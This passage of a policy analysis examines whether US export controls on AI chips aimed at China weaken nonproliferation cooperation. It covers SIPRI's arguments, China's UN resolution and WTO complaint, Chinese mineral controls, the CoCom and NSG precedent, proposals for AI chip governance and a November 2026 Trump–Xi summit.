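Before these statements, ChinaTalk expected the bill to do limited damage to alliances. It notes that Washington has negotiated with both governments for years, and that they have tacitly accepted the foreign direct product rule as a way to stop smuggling through other countries. It also argues that the bill threatens particular companies' profits, whereas Reagan's 1982 pipeline sanctions threatened what European leaders saw as a vital energy supply. These are good reasons to doubt that the MATCH Act would break up the alliance. They are less useful for judging whether Dutch officials would keep volunteering information and enforcing controls carefully after Washington had overruled them.

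Neutral wording has worked best for EUV machines, which only one company makes and a single government can refuse to license. It has done much less to restrict servicing, spare parts and older equipment, where a determined policy against China needs wider powers or closer agreement among allies. Neutral wording lets Dutch and Japanese ministers restrict China without announcing a campaign against it, and relax the restrictions quietly if relations with Beijing improve. That freedom is much of the appeal for them, but American supporters of the MATCH Act see it as a gap to close.

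## What targeting China does to cooperation against proliferation

Dutch and Japanese ministers avoid naming China partly because they fear retaliation against their own trade. Arms control specialists worry more broadly that China might stop cooperating against proliferation. China has nuclear weapons, belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and exports large quantities of dual-use goods, so controls on many weapons would be much less effective without its cooperation.

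### How the damage is supposed to happen

In a June 2026 paper, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI argue that targeted controls weaken the regimes in several ways. The first is a loss of legitimacy. Many governments outside the regimes use their lists as a guide for national laws. They can do so without taking sides, because the lists apply to every destination and address shared dangers. If large powers use export controls to hold back a rival, other governments have less reason to see a controlled item as a shared concern.

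The second is a loss of trust, for which the paper blames both Washington and Beijing. China has suddenly imposed controls on minerals, and in some cases quickly withdrawn them, without a clear technical justification. The United States has used controls to win trade concessions from China. A government that has seen a country drop a security rule after a tariff deal will be more sceptical of the next rule that country proposes.

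Controls adopted outside the regimes also bypass shared technical review, in which experts from many governments assess a technology and compare ways of describing it. Finally, licensing offices have limited staff, and SIPRI warns that using export controls as a bargaining tool puts more pressure on them and could weaken their oversight of sensitive goods. The US export control bureau is one of these offices, and by 2023 its budget had been flat for years.

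The argument about technical review is the weakest for chips, since Washington corrected its own thresholds faster than Wassenaar could have.

SIPRI says the Biden administration went well beyond the regimes' lists but kept to national security aims and supported the regimes' work, whereas the Trump administration has used controls as leverage in negotiations. Strategic denial requires a government to single out a rival, but not to sell exemptions, as Washington did when it took a share of H20 revenue. A US administration that never traded chip access for other benefits would avoid much of the loss of trust, though not the objection that it was targeting one country.

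These are mostly predictions about how governments will react. SIPRI concedes that China might keep using its own export controls coercively even if everyone else stopped.

### China's resolution at the United Nations

China has taken the legitimacy argument to the UN General Assembly, where it introduced a resolution in 2021 on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 27 sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Kazakhstan (*The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation*, 2021). The Assembly adopted the resolution that December with 78 votes in favor, about 40% of the UN's 193 members, 53 against and 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021).

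China submitted new versions of the resolution in 2022, 2024 and 2026. According to United Nations records, a separate committee vote in 2024 on one paragraph of the preamble went 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions. The number of votes against was the same as in 2021, though a vote on one paragraph is not strictly comparable with a vote on a whole resolution.

The 2026 version of China's resolution urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations and defends developing countries' right to use technology peacefully, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The UN General Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun linked the resolution to the rapid development of AI and condemned attempts to build a technological "iron curtain", according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026). Guo said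 the vote in favour was again high but gave no figures.

The votes show that many governments share China's complaint and that a consistent group rejects it. They are not evidence that the chip rules of October 2022 caused the complaint, because the first resolution came ten months earlier. Earlier US restrictions on Chinese technology companies may have contributed, and developing countries had criticised the supplier regimes for decades.

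China also bases its case on the nonproliferation system's existing commitments. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022) opens by recalling the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. China is asking for that promise to cover more technologies. Its reliance on the treaty suggests that it does not want to abandon it.

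### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

In December 2022, two months after the first chip rules, China requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the opening step in a trade dispute. WTO rules generally forbid restrictions on exports and require members to treat one another equally. A licence requirement that applies to China but not to the Netherlands is hard to reconcile with either rule, so the United States has to rely on an exception.

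The security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. It covers fissionable materials, trade in arms and other supplies for armed forces, and measures taken in wartime or another international emergency. Nuclear nonproliferation controls fit easily under the first category. A government that restricts chip exports to all of China has to argue that the chips indirectly supply the Chinese military or that its rivalry with China amounts to an emergency.

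The United States maintains that each government judges its own security interests and that WTO panels cannot review that judgment. A panel disagreed in 2019, ruling in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that it could examine whether an emergency existed. Even a clear Chinese victory might change little, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing.

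China's position is also awkward, because it lost a WTO case in 2014 over its own restrictions on rare earth exports. Its complaint about the chip rules lets China object to them publicly without affecting its commitments on weapons.

### Controls on minerals

China's mineral controls have hurt other countries far more. Since 2023 China has required licences for a growing list of critical materials and the technology for processing them. SIPRI describes these controls as a response first to US technology restrictions and later to higher US tariffs. China has also used export controls against Japan, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, and against European companies that it accused of arming Taiwan. Licence applications also benefit Beijing by revealing which foreign companies depend on Chinese supplies.

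In October 2025 China announced that some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need its permission. The measure closely imitated the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended it a month later as part of a trade truce, but rare earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

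China's own export controls are the best evidence for SIPRI's warning that targeted controls invite more targeted controls. They also show how nonproliferation can lose its meaning as a justification. China says its controls serve national security and help it meet its nonproliferation obligations, though they go far beyond the export control regimes' lists. The United States similarly stretched the term "nonproliferation" to restrict work in Chinese chip factories. If both governments use the term this way, an exporter in a third country will find it harder to recognise a warning about an actual weapons programme.

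### Whether China has cooperated less

The strongest version of the claim would be true only if China had relaxed its nuclear or missile controls, or withheld help against proliferators, because of the chip rules. SIPRI gives no example of this, and China's public statements suggest otherwise. Its late-2025 white paper on arms control highlights its active part in the NSG and its contacts with the other three regimes. The paper was written for foreign readers and is weak evidence of what China does, but it shows that Beijing still wants credit for taking part in these regimes' work.

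Cooperation has also suffered for reasons unrelated to chips. In May 2022, five months before the chip rules, China and Russia vetoed new UN sanctions on North Korea over its missile tests. In July 2024, China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation, citing US arms sales to Taiwan, although by then it had faced chip restrictions for almost two years. China is evidently willing to use nonproliferation talks as leverage, so it could suspend them over chips too.

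Outsiders would struggle to detect a quieter withdrawal of cooperation. If Chinese officials took longer to act on a tip about a front company buying missile parts, only a few people in either government would know. The public record therefore shows only that targeting China has led to protests and trade retaliation, with no documented loss of cooperation on nuclear or missile exports.

### The Soviet Union as target and partner

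The Cold War offers the best reason to expect that cooperation can survive controls aimed at China. While CoCom was restricting the Soviet Union's access to technology, American and Soviet diplomats jointly chaired the disarmament conference in Geneva that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts, which left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They agreed on the article in January 1968, and the treaty opened for signature that July.

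The Soviet Union founded the NSG with six other countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and Japan), all of them members of CoCom. The six coordinated nuclear exports with the Soviet Union while withholding computers and machine tools from it.

Soviet-American cooperation against proliferation also produced results. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the report, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and it did not carry out the test. In 1982, during the dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline, the two countries began regular talks on nonproliferation.

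Having CoCom and the NSG as separate institutions helped the Soviet Union cooperate on nonproliferation while under embargo. Soviet officials never had to endorse CoCom's lists, and CoCom's members never had to defend the embargo at NSG meetings. But the Soviet Union's own interests mattered more. It feared a West German bomb, and because it could make its own reactors and enrichment plants, the nuclear controls cost it only some export sales.

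The two sets of controls also covered mostly different goods. There was some overlap because CoCom had an atomic energy list, but the NSG's first guidelines dealt with specifically nuclear items such as reactor parts and reprocessing plants. The group published them in 1978 and held no full meeting until 1991. It did not adopt its dual-use list until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. That list included the machine tools and electronics that CoCom's members had argued over for decades.

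The precedent is therefore strong for weapons-specific goods but offers almost no evidence about dual-use ones. Moscow and CoCom's members never had to jointly control the same machine tools that CoCom was denying to Soviet factories.

### When the same chips serve both purposes

If the United States asked China to help keep large numbers of advanced AI chips away from terrorists and criminal groups, China would be helping to police a product that it cannot freely buy. The Soviet Union avoided that position. If Chinese firms later made comparable chips, they would also have a commercial reason to sell them to the countries and companies that the United States refuses to supply.

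Cooperation on monitoring is harder. Governments might create a register of where each chip is to keep chips from criminals, but it would also show American officials which chips had been smuggled to Chinese companies. Moscow did not face this problem with nuclear inspections, because inspectors checked the plants of states without nuclear weapons and learned little about the Soviet arsenal. China has already shown suspicion of chip monitoring. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip.

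The United States and China could restore some of the old separation by agreeing on how to protect the weights of dangerous models, or on when developers should not publish them, and leaving chips out of the agreement. Chinese companies' decisions matter a great deal here. Moonshot, for example, plans to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Chip controls do not stop a company from publishing a finished model. They might even encourage it, since a developer with few chips can serve fewer customers itself and has less to lose by giving the model away.

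### An agreement that uses chips as the reward

Some proposals for governing AI depend on access to chips as an incentive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for the largest training runs and monitor whether states complied. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let states import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of AI companies.

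The agreement would start with a unique identity for each chip and a central register. Later steps would add records of every transfer, random audits and security features built into the chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The plan assumes that better models will continue to need much more computing power, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if more efficient training methods removed that need.

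Belfield describes the agreement as building on the current export controls, but it would change their purpose. China could qualify for chips by regulating its developers and admitting auditors, much as a state can buy reactors after accepting inspections. No regulation would be enough to qualify under Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. The United States would have to choose between offering China chips in return for compliance and withholding them to stay ahead.

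Washington could try to run the agreement without China. It would still have leverage over smaller states as long as they had no other source of comparable chips. This nonproliferation regime would cover every state except China, and it would last only until Chinese manufacturers could supply the states that the agency had refused to certify. Belfield's plan for a joint American and allied AI project leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase. By then China might need imported chips much less, which would weaken its main incentive to join.

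### A strategy that separates terrorists from China

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang ask less of China in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which divides policy into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence concerns the great powers, each of which could sabotage a rival's attempt to gain decisive superiority through AI, for example with a cyberattack on its data centres. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous models and the chips that run them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness largely means building strength at home, including chip factories.

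Under this strategy, China is a rival in two of the three areas and a possible partner in the third. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers worked together against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons while threatening each other with their own. China has a similar interest in keeping tools for mass cyberattacks away from criminals, whoever leads in AI. It could act on that interest without opening its most advanced laboratories to foreign inspectors, which makes the proposal easier for Beijing to accept than Belfield's.

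The practical measures make cooperation difficult. The strategy would have governments track advanced chips as closely as nuclear material, so China would face the problem of the shared register. Current US policy also mixes purposes that the strategy separates. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres cites dangers such as cyberattacks but singles out customers by country. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a tracking system run by the bureau behind that rule would be used only against terrorists.

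The two kinds of control would be more credibly separate if they had different rules and staff. One office could screen every large buyer for links to terrorism or crime and share its warnings with Beijing, while another enforced the restrictions on China. This would copy the Cold War arrangement as closely as is possible with chips, though both offices would still be watching the same shipments.

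### The Shenzhen summit of November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after the United States announced the data centre rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry had also accused Washington of breaking common understandings between the two countries. The commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

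The meeting went ahead, but neither government announced a change to the chip controls, and China's account of it did not mention them. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports his view that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind in doing so.

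On AI, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, and that competition between the countries would not affect this. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it reports no agreement on military use. The agreement Bessent described would go considerably further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which was that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

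Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but told NBC News that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions, B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) reports. The leaders had already agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

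The part of the summit that bore most directly on proliferation was a separate meeting with Vladimir Putin the same day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. China made this promise two days after denouncing the new chip rule as coercion. A promise to talk is easy to make, and the declaration sets no date or agenda, but Beijing did not publicly make its promise conditional on relief from the chip controls.

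Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists the truce, a plan for tariff cuts and better communication on AI risks among the results of their earlier meetings. If the truce collapses, China's response will show whether it keeps the talks on AI and nuclear weapons separate from the dispute over trade and chips.
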